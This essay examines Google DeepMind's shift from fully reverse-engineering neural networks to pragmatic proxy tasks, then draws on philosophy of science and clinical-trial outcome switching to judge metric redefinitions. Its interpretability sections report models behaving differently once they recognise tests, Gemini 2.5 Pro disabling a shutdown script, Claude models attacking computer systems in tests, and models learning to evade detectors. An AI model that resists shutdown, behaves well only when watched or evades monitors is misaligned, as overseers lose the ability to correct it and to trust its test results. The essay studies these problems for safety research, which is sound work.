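If a model can recognise a test, its behaviour in that test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Some researchers therefore study what happens inside the model, in a field called *mechanistic interpretability*. Its original goal was to reverse-engineer neural networks by breaking them into parts that people can understand and explaining how those parts produce the network's behaviour. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up that goal, partly because its main method had done badly on a practical task. The team now judges its work by success on practical tasks.

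### Taking a network apart

Early research on image-recognition networks made the goal look realistic. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, describes a car detector that worked by checking for active wheel detectors below the car. But most neurons in language models responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many of them. An invented network with two neurons could store three concepts like this:

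| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Music | −0.5 | −0.87 |

When this network reads about cars, both neurons change, and neither of them means "car". A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to recover the patterns:

1. They run a large amount of text through the model and record its *activations*, the numbers its neurons produce, at one layer. Each word or part of a word gives a long list of numbers.
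2. They train the autoencoder to describe each list as a sum of entries from a dictionary, which it learns during training. The dictionary is much longer than the list, and some of DeepMind's had about 131,000 entries.
3. Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding the list inaccurately and for using many entries at once. In the example, it would learn to describe −0.5 and 0.87 as "cars" alone.
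4. Researchers, or another AI model, read the texts that activate an entry most strongly and work out what it seems to stand for.
5. They can test this guess by strengthening the entry. When Anthropic did this with an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, although Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. In April 2024 the main goals of Google DeepMind's team were to study how sparse autoencoders work and to apply them to larger models. The team measured progress mainly by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activations with a given number of features. Nobody knew how accurate an autoencoder had to be to be useful.

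### A simple probe does better

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of the DeepMind team reported a test of whether autoencoders helped to detect harmful requests, a task that people care about for other reasons. They expected a detector based on a few understandable concepts not to rely on accidental quirks of its training examples, and so to work better on unfamiliar requests.

Researchers trained detectors for Google's Gemma 2 model on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks. Some harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked only for a harmless task, such as counting its words. The requests from other sources used jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training data.

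The baseline was a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. It takes little compute and is not designed to find understandable concepts. The score was the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training requests and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

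A detector using one dictionary entry could not fit the training data. With about 20 entries, it did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder had discarded information that the detector needed. A linear probe trained on its rebuilt activations scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar requests than the original probe, so it would rank about one pair in 20 the wrong way round, compared with about one in 1,000 for the original.

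Autoencoders did help to prepare the test by revealing that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by looking for question marks. The team removed such clues before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match autoencoders at finding such flaws and at several other tasks. Two of the DeepMind researchers co-wrote that paper, so it is not fully independent confirmation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that the apparent advantage of some autoencoder detectors shrinks when the baseline can also use the whole prompt.

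Smith and colleagues also corrected a measure that could make an autoencoder seem more understandable than it is. Researchers usually averaged a score over all the dictionary entries. Suppose 990 entries are clear but each is active on only one word in 10,000, while ten are unintelligible and each is active on three words in ten. Then 99% of the entries are clear, but they account for only 3% of the activity (990 of 30,990 activations per 10,000 words). Weighting entries by how often they are active corrects for this, much as Facebook switched from counting hateful posts to counting views of them.

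### The pragmatic programme

The team cut back its research on autoencoders but kept them as a tool for exploring models. In December 2025 its leader, Neel Nanda, and seven colleagues described a new approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Under this approach, researchers start with a long-term aim, such as stopping future models from behaving differently in tests. They then choose a *proxy task*, a measurable stand-in that they can attempt on today's models. They try the simplest methods first and invent new ones only if those fail.

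Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activations linked to this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had calculated the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. The subtraction itself might have caused some of the bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues doubt this, but say researchers need to check.

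Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task first. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they solved the problem without examining the model's internals.

The team has therefore widened its field. It used to study a model's internals to explain the model's behaviour, and it now also accepts work that only studies internals or only explains behaviour. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that this is broader than mechanistic interpretability.

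### The case for full understanding

Four days later, Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares partial methods to finding a bug by printing a few of a program's values, and the original goal to using a debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs and can expose unnoticed wrong assumptions. Gao also argues that a safety method that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning on a new kind of model.

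Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding. For example, they can replace a network's activations with the values their explanations predict, then check whether the network still works. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones. A 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved over two dozen components with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in all. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

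The comparison favours the new method because the models it explains were designed to be easy to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a network's weights to zero, which made the network less capable. They had not managed to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the network understandable, and leading models are thousands of times larger.

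One commenter on Gao's essay objected that nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that if an approximate explanation is enough, the goal is no longer very different from the pragmatic one. Another argued that simple detectors are limited because a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it. A commenter on the DeepMind essay pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their discoveries. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, but think too many people in the field already prefer it.

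In his essay, Amodei announced a third standard. Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is still demanding, though it doesn't require complete reverse-engineering. Amodei put no number on "reliably" or "most", and nobody knows how many problems a model has. As with Facebook's proactive rate, finding many problems does not show how many remain. Researchers can know the total if they plant the problems themselves.

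### What the 2026 results support

Methods that look inside models have had mixed results in tests with planted problems. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI investigator tried to identify hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Five internal tools raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models but made little difference on another. The best tools that only prompted the model did better. By this measure, the internal tools did not find "most" problems, although the benchmark did not test Anthropic's own full procedure.

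*Pando* (2026) explains when it helps to examine a model's internals. If a model explained its decisions faithfully, questioning it worked at least as well as any internal method. If it gave no explanation or a false one, some internal methods were useful. This second case matters more for safety and may become more common. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The method that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown would be less useful with such a model.

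Lindsey says this is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. The team used to focus on fully understanding how models work, and now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. The team has helped investigate why Claude models attacked real computer systems during tests. This shows demand for the pragmatic approach, but it doesn't yet show how often the findings are right.

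The ambitious side also made progress. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports explanations for about 15% of the individual nonzero weights in one of the simplified models, compared with 0.4% in a small ordinary model. Most of the nonzero weights still have no explanation.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability start-up Goodfire made a bolder claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable without an autoencoder. For instance, he says a famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both. If he is right, the failure of autoencoders is weak evidence that people can't understand networks, because there was much less to untangle than researchers thought.

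The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the hypothesis little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in optimism about the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Goodfire has discussed an acquisition or partnership with OpenAI. Nobody has yet reverse-engineered a leading model, so the 2026 results give DeepMind little reason to regret its decision.

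### Learning or a lower bar?

DeepMind's change of goal looks more like learning than most changes companies make under criticism. The team published its failed test, including the prediction it had got wrong, about nine months before it announced the new programme. Nanda had also said openly that he expected less. Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, described a more modest hope of detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. In the December essay, the team answered the question "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" with "Maybe?" and conceded that, strictly speaking, it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering.

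Methods can also fail the new tasks, as the harmful-request test and *AuditBench* show. If an autoencoder does worse than a linear probe, it has clearly failed, whereas a small reduction in reconstruction error was hard to interpret.

But the new standard is also more comfortable for the team, which no longer has to explain slow progress towards a goal it describes as "far out of reach". The team denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google. Being free to use any method also makes success easier. Solving the shutdown problem by reading Gemini's reasoning was useful safety work, but it did not show that studying a model's internals is worthwhile. Showing that requires comparing such study with simpler methods, as the team did in March 2025.

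The programme's timing rules are a weakness because they let researchers on exploratory projects choose the proxy task after seeing their results. If a useless method has a 10% chance of passing any given task by luck, a team that tries it on ten unrelated tasks has a 65% chance of passing at least one. Readers could allow for this if teams published every task they tried, or named the task before they began.

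A task can also be too easy. Nanda and colleagues praise an experiment in which researchers uncovered a goal that others had planted in a model, but note that the training data included some obviously suspicious documents, so a good search tool could have found much of the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether tools that find planted behaviours will also find those that arise naturally.

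Nanda and colleagues themselves point out that a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss a model that lies more carefully. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which a method would pass the task but fail at the real goal. For the lie detector, that would mean testing it on models that lie without announcing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

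DeepMind advises changing the proxy task when it stops tracking the long-term aim. This is sensible, but it means the team expects to keep redefining success. The team could make those changes easier to judge by running the same method on the old and new tasks and publishing both results.

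## How to tell conceptual progress from strategic redefinition

Google DeepMind's interpretability team expects to keep changing its proxy tasks, and other organisations will keep revising their metrics. Long before disputes about software, philosophers of science and psychologists developed much of the theory for judging whether a new definition is better.

### Lakatos and the polyhedra

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied redefinition in mathematics, where money is seldom at stake. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) is a dialogue between a teacher and pupils about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. In the 18th century, Leonhard Euler noticed the pattern V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are a polyhedron's numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The pattern also holds for pyramids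 and prisms.

A teacher offers a proof that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron. One pupil, Alpha, finds exceptions, and another, Delta, changes the definition of "polyhedron" to exclude each one.

| Alpha's exception | V − E + F | Delta's new requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | A polyhedron is a surface, so this is two polyhedra |
| Two triangular pyramids that share an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | Exactly two faces meet at every edge |
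| A picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Through any point, some plane cuts the shape in a single piece |

Alpha sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as any shape for which V − E + F = 2. Nobody could then refute the theorem or learn anything from it. Real mathematicians came close to doing this. Lakatos's footnotes quote Ludwig Schläfli, who in 1852 refused to call a star-shaped solid a genuine polyhedron because it broke the formula.

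The teacher calls Delta's method "monsterbarring" and rejects it as "a sometimes deft but always ad hoc redefinition". He also refuses to save his own proof with sentences that begin "I meant", because he would be changing his position while pretending to explain it.

Delta's method can also exclude shapes that obey the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of a cube with a square hole drilled through it. A ban on tunnels would exclude this shape, even though its 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces fit the formula.

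Even so, the search for exceptions led to useful ideas. The blog post *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that "Eulerian", the pupils' word for shapes that obey the formula, turned out to name a category worth having, the shapes that someone could mould into a ball without tearing them. Mathematicians later found a rule that also covers the picture frame. If no face has a hole in it, V − E + F is 2 for a shape without a tunnel, 0 with one tunnel and −2 with two. This rule explains both the picture frame and the cube, whereas Delta's definitions only excluded the picture frame.

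In *Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus*, the sociologist David Bloor (1978) draws a more sceptical lesson, reading Lakatos as denying that nature supplies any correct boundaries for definitions to match. People negotiate what counts as an exception, and Bloor asks what they stand to gain or lose. That is a good question to ask about Northpointe or Tesla. But it does not follow that all negotiated definitions are equally good, since the rule about tunnels gives the same number no matter who benefits from it.

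Lakatos later applied similar ideas to science. He judged a whole series of theories together and called the series a research programme. Scientists protect its central claims by adjusting the assumptions around them. If a planet strays from its predicted path, for example, they look for an unseen body pulling on it before they give up Newton's laws. Lakatos thought this reasonable as long as the adjusted theories predicted new facts and some of the predictions came true. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, and it did. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, which had predicted that workers would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society. Neither happened, and Marxists explained each failure afterwards.

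A series of definitions can be judged in the same way, by whether each new one helped anyone discover something. The definition of honesty in the MASK benchmark did, because it helped researchers show that larger models were no more honest than smaller ones. Tesla's successive definitions of "self-driving" have mostly moved towards what its cars could already do. However, Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, so his theory doesn't specify when its defenders must abandon it.

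### Carnap and the whale

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* sets out his four criteria. The new concept should be exact, similar enough to the old one to do its job, and fruitful, meaning useful for stating general laws or connecting with other knowledge. It should also be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

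The criteria of usefulness and similarity to ordinary usage can conflict. People used to count whales as fish, and biologists departed from that usage when they excluded whales. Carnap approved because the narrower concept was more useful in biology. He therefore allowed a new definition to reclassify even clear cases if the benefit was great enough.

Peter Strawson, a British philosopher, objected that replacing a vague concept with an exact one does not solve the original problem but only serves "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from vague language and disappear once somebody states them exactly. For example, he showed that a puzzle about scientific evidence arose from mixing up two meanings of "confirmed", which can mean that evidence has made a claim more likely or that the claim is now likely to be true. A medical test that raises the chance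 that a patient has a disease from 1% to 20% confirms the diagnosis in the first sense, but the diagnosis is still probably wrong.

Separating two meanings is progress, but Strawson's objection would still apply if a patient asked whether a diagnosis was likely to be right and the doctor replied that the test supported it. The doctor would be using one meaning to evade a question about the other.

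Carnap thought that some explications served a given purpose better than others, but that none was uniquely correct. Howard Stein, another philosopher, added that people cannot use a proposed concept's own terms to settle which concept is better. Upstart did something like this when it used accuracy both to choose its lending model and to judge whether a fairer model was acceptable. To avoid this circularity, the two sides would have to agree on what the measure is for before they compare candidate measures.

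### Construct validity

Psychologists could not check a test of a trait such as anxiety against the anxiety itself. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed checking it against the predictions of a theory of anxiety. Scores should rise before an exam, for example, and fall after a treatment that works. If a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may be flawed. A single failure therefore rarely shows which is at fault, so the owner of a bad test can blame the theory or the experiment instead.

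Jacobs and Wallach combined several later versions of this theory into seven questions about a metric:

- Do the results look plausible? (*face validity*)
- Does it cover everything relevant to the construct and nothing else? (*content validity*)
- Does it agree with other sound measures of the same construct? (*convergent validity*)
- Does it avoid measuring something else by accident? (*discriminant validity*)
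- Does it predict related facts that went into neither the metric nor its design? (*predictive validity*)
- Does it support well-founded hypotheses about the construct? (*hypothesis validity*)
- What happens when people use it? (*consequential validity*)

They also ask whether a metric is reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when nothing has changed. Their example is software that American school districts use to rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. It gave Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which suggests that the ratings are unreliable. It gave Sarah Wysocki a low score although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all praised her work, which suggests that the ratings also lack convergent validity.

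*Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), a paper on measuring bias in language software, explains that an unreliable measure may rest on a sound theory and need only a better procedure. An owner who answers complaints about an unreliable metric by changing what it is meant to measure has therefore changed more than the fault required.

Convergent validity makes it hard to improve a concept, because people distrust a new measure that disagrees with the established one but have no use for one that agrees with it perfectly. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that a new measure should differ only slightly and that its designers should justify the differences. This is sensible when the old measure is good, but agreement with a bad one is falsely reassuring, as it would be if COMPAS agreed with other risk scores that also treat arrests as crimes. In that case, a large difference is a reason to demand an explanation,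 not to reject the new measure.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to language models that grade the output of other models. If a developer replaces the grader, scores can change even though the written definition and the tested model stay the same.

### Six questions for a new definition

These theories suggest six practical tests.

- **Does the owner still report the old measure beside the new one?** If so, readers can see what the change did, and the owner cannot pretend to have meant the new definition all along.
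- **Did the change come before or after a bad result?** Delta changed the definition only when Alpha found an exception.
- **Can the new measure turn out badly for its owner, and has it?** Alpha's mock definition could never embarrass anybody who used it.
- **Does it sort the clear cases correctly?** Carnap allowed exceptions, but the owner has to show what people gain from them.
- **Can outsiders calculate it?** If they can't, they have to take its exactness on trust.
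- **Would the owner accept it from a rival?** This is a rough way to judge a definition from outside, as Stein's point requires.

The table applies them to the eight cases, with separate rows for Tesla and Waymo. The answers about rivals are mostly guesses.

| Change | Old measure kept? | Timing | Can turn out badly? | Clear cases | Outsiders can calculate it? | Acceptable from a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
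| Insurers and lenders: "fair" means accurate | In credit, until 2026 | After protests | Yes, and slightly did | Ignores bad luck | Rarely | Yes |
| Northpointe: predictive parity | ProPublica gave both | After | Yes, for women | Fails on Hedden's coins | Yes | Probably |
| Facebook: removals to prevalence | Partly | After boycott, before leak | Yes, for violent content | Misses concentrated abuse | No | Probably |
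| Tesla: "autonomous or similar" | As a separate goal | After missed dates | Hardly | May count supervised cars | Partly | Doubtful |
| Waymo: disengagements to crashes | Useless without test drivers | No bad result known | Yes | Misses blocked ambulances | Yes | Probably |
| Anthropic: pausing to reporting risk | As advice to industry | As thresholds approached | Yes, at little cost | Permits risky releases | Partly | Asks industry for more |
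| Anthropic: junior researcher to doubled progress | No | After doubts | Yes, and did | Misses an early warning | No | Unclear |
| MASK: truthfulness to honesty | Yes | No bad result of its own | Yes, for leading models | Good, except refusals | Mostly | Yes |
| DeepMind: full understanding to proxy tasks | No | After a failed test | Yes, and did | Can credit unrelated methods | Often | Yes |

MASK and Waymo's crash rates do well on nearly every test, and the definition in Elon Musk's pay award does badly on most. The others have mixed results, for different reasons.

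Anthropic's change to its threshold for automated research looks bad because of its timing and because the old measure was lost, but the company has since declared the new threshold met. DeepMind also changed its goal after a bad result, but it had designed and published the damaging test itself. An organisation has a stronger claim to have learned from exceptions to its theory if it looked for them itself than if it waited for a journalist to find them.

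Northpointe's definition does well on most of the tests, but Northpointe still failed to answer ProPublica's charge. The tests assess only the definition, and the mistake was in the conclusion the company drew from it. Readers have to check separately whether a good measure supports the claim a company bases on it.

Insurers would gladly have accepted actuarial fairness from their rivals, because it protected the whole industry from regulation. Asking whether a company would accept the same definition from a rival is therefore a weak test when competitors share an interest in that definition. The test is more useful for judging Anthropic, which recommends stricter safeguards to the whole industry than it promises to adopt alone.

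The questions about bad results, clear cases and outside calculation matter most because they are about whether the measure is good. Timing is better evidence of motive than of the measure's quality, and keeping the old measure is mostly a matter of good conduct.

### From removals to prevalence

Facebook's move from removal figures to prevalence shows that one change can be both conceptual progress and strategic redefinition. Facebook kept publishing its old headline figure, the proactive rate, so readers could compare it with the new one. But neither figure gave the share of all hate speech that Facebook removed.

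The timing depends on which event counts as the change. Facebook adopted the prevalence measure before the leak, but also stressed it afterwards, when it was useful as a defence.

Prevalence can show that a company is doing worse, as it did when violent content on Facebook rose. It also ranks some clear cases better than a count of removals does, because it reflects how many people saw a post. But a thousand hateful messages that all reach one teenager count the same as a thousand that each reach a different adult, and most people would think the first situation worse.

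Outsiders cannot calculate prevalence because they have neither the sample of views nor the labels. Facebook would probably accept prevalence as a measure if a competitor reported it, although it might also want to know the competitor's removal rate.

Prevalence was conceptual progress as a measure of how often people see hate speech. But using it to answer how much hate speech Facebook removed changed the subject, and Strawson's objection applies in full to that use. Facebook could have avoided the objection by publishing its rough estimate of the share of hate speech it removed alongside prevalence.

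### From truthfulness to honesty

The MASK benchmark separates a model's honesty from its accuracy, much as Carnap separated two meanings of "confirmed". It reports both, so nobody has to give up the old accuracy measure to use the new honesty measure.

Several of the researchers had criticised the distinction in the *Safetywashing* paper, so their change of mind was public. They were measuring other people's models, so no bad result of their own prompted the change.

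For the same reason, the poor results of leading models are weaker evidence of good faith than they would be if a company that sold such a model had published them. They do show that the measure can make the developers it is meant to assess look bad.

MASK also correctly classifies the clear case of an honest mistake. It handles refusals less well, but it reports a separate figure for evasions, so readers can see the problem. Outsiders can run most of the benchmark, and it applies the same rules to every developer.

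This change was progress by almost every test, yet a company could use it strategically. Suppose a company's small model scores badly on TruthfulQA, and the company starts advertising how rarely the model lies on MASK. The model may rarely lie only because it knows too little to have consistent beliefs. The definition would be as good as before, but the company would be using it to stop people asking whether the model's answers are true.

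### How the tests fail

Honest researchers often revise a definition after a surprise. Lakatos argued that exceptions show mathematicians what they should have meant by a term. A strict rule against changing a measure after a bad result would have forced DeepMind to keep judging its autoencoders by how well they reconstructed a model's activations, even after they had lost to a much simpler method.

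A new definition of success can be an improvement even when it benefits the company that adopts it. Waymo stood to gain when it rejected disengagements as a measure of safety, but it correctly argued that the measure rewarded easy routes and test drivers who were slow to take control.

The most serious weakness of these tests is that a careful company can set out to pass them. It could privately try a dozen reasonable measures on its past data and choose the one with the most flattering trend. It could then announce that measure before the next results, keep the old one in an appendix, publish the data and invite its rivals to do the same.

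Medical research shows how much the choice of definition can matter. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study that reanalysed one trial using eight definitions of bleeding. Depending on the definition, the treatment's effect ranged from cutting the odds of bleeding by about three quarters (an odds ratio of 0.23) to making almost no difference (0.94). Someone who reported only the best of the eight results would still have calculated it correctly from real data. The only protection is to ask which other measures the system's owner considered and what they would have shown.

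### Testing the critics

Critics should face the same questions, with one adjustment. A critic's measure should be able to turn out well for the company it criticises.

ProPublica's use of error rates fits conceptual progress better than strategic redefinition. Its reporters published Northpointe's preferred figures beside their own, and they released enough data for a later researcher to find a serious mistake in it. If COMPAS had made equal errors for Black and white defendants, the same calculation would have shown that.

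The Anti-Defamation League's estimate of the total views of hate speech does worse, because on a platform of Facebook's size almost any prevalence above zero gives an alarming number. The ADL's 2026 test of Instagram has a similar fault. The ADL chose the posts by its own definition of hate, so Instagram could do badly even if it enforced its own rules perfectly. An independent panel could label the posts under both the ADL's definition and Instagram's, to show how many of the posts Instagram left up broke Instagram's rules.

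Medicine offers a better model for critics. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked whether clinical trials had reported the results they had promised. The team put every coding sheet online so that the researchers they criticised could dispute the coding, and acknowledged two errors among 756 discrepancies. They also said they had added two outcomes of their own after writing their plan.

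### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Before a clinical trial begins, researchers are supposed to register a *primary outcome*, the main result by which they will judge the treatment, such as deaths within a year. Reporting a different outcome instead is called *outcome switching*. It is the best-studied form of changing a measure after the fact, because registries record what researchers originally planned.

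Goldacre and colleagues examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over about six weeks in 2015. They counted a changed outcome as correct if the article declared the change, yet 58 of the trials still had discrepancies. The articles contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial.

Switching is common elsewhere too. *Discrepancy review* cites pooled estimates that 29% to 37% of registered studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found switching in 23 of 101 trials, all of it undisclosed. In five of the 23, researchers had kept the outcome but changed its definition, such as its time frame. A reader who compared only the names of the outcomes would have missed these changes, just as a reader of Anthropic's policy could miss a narrower standard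 that was still called ASL-3.

It is harder to tell whether researchers switch outcomes to get better results. In the colorectal study, the change favoured a statistically significant result in six of the 16 trials where the reviewers could judge this. An older study that Prieto and colleagues cite found the same in 19 of 23 cases. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found that trials with a changed outcome reported larger effects, even after allowing for other sources of bias. This is good evidence that switching distorts medical knowledge overall, but not that any particular researcher cheated.

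There are sometimes good reasons to change how success is measured. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* reports that 104 of 212 trials changed a primary outcome. Researchers were learning about a new disease as they treated it, so some of them probably found a better outcome to measure. But only 16 of the 104 trials gave a justification, so for the rest, readers cannot tell improvements from changes made for convenience.

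### What each remedy prevents

Four remedies could make changes of definition easier to judge, and each deals with a different problem.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the definition in advance | Choosing a measure after seeing the results | The definition is vague, late or bad |
| Reporting both measures for a time | Hiding a decline behind a break in the figures | The new measure is still a flattering choice |
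| Outside control of the metric | Owners setting and marking their own test | The outsiders have interests too, or lack power |
| A public changelog | Silent changes | Nobody reads it, or it gives no real reason |

Fixing a definition in advance works only if somebody enforces the deadline. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* looked at psychiatry journals that required registration before a trial began. Of 160 registered trials, 61 were registered late, 30 of them by at least a year. The definition also has to be exact. A plan to measure "bleeding" would have permitted all eight versions in the case study, so Prieto and colleagues want researchers to specify what they will measure, how, when, and how they will combine the results.

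The evidence is more encouraging for trials with proper records. Prieto and colleagues describe a review of 600 trials that found a registry entry or a plan for only 123. The reviewers judged 110 of those 123 to be free of bias in their choice of primary outcome. Registration may not account for all of this, since trials with good records may also have more careful researchers.

Fixed definitions would cause more problems for companies than they do for medical researchers. A trial ends after a few years, whereas a platform may use the same metric for decades while its users and products change. A company could instead fix the rules for changing a definition, including who must approve the change and what evidence they need. OpenAI could have written its standard for Critical models before it had such a model, and still set up a public procedure for correcting the standard.

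Reporting both the old and new measures for a time keeps the record continuous. Suppose a platform's rate of abuse is 8% by the old measure and 5% by the new one in the same quarter. If the rate is 6% by the new measure a year later, readers know it has risen. Without the overlap, they might compare the 6% with the old 8% and think the rate had fallen. Reporting both works better for figures than for promises. Anthropic, for example, could not both keep and drop its implied commitment to pause.

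Outside control is the strongest remedy when the outsiders can set the definition, obtain the data and enforce the result. The federal rules on crash reports gave researchers much of what they needed to check Waymo. The medical journals had less success, although all five in Goldacre and colleagues' study officially endorsed the guidelines that authors were breaking. The team sent the journals 58 letters of correction. The journals published 23, and two of them published none. *Discrepancy review* therefore tests having a reviewer compare the article with the registered plan before publication.

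Outsiders can also redefine success to suit themselves. Lenders benefited when their regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, removed the effects test from its credit rules. A public body should therefore publish its reasons for a change and the expected effects, just as a company should.

A changelog is the easiest of the four remedies, and trial registries show its limits. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined 292 German trials and found that 161 had changed a primary outcome. The published article mentioned the change for only two of the 161. In 41 trials, the article matched the latest registry entry, so readers could discover the change only by checking older versions of the entry.

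Changelogs would be more useful if each entry included the most recent result under both the old and the new definition. Readers could then see whether the change had turned a failure into a success, and could ask why without guessing at anyone's motives.
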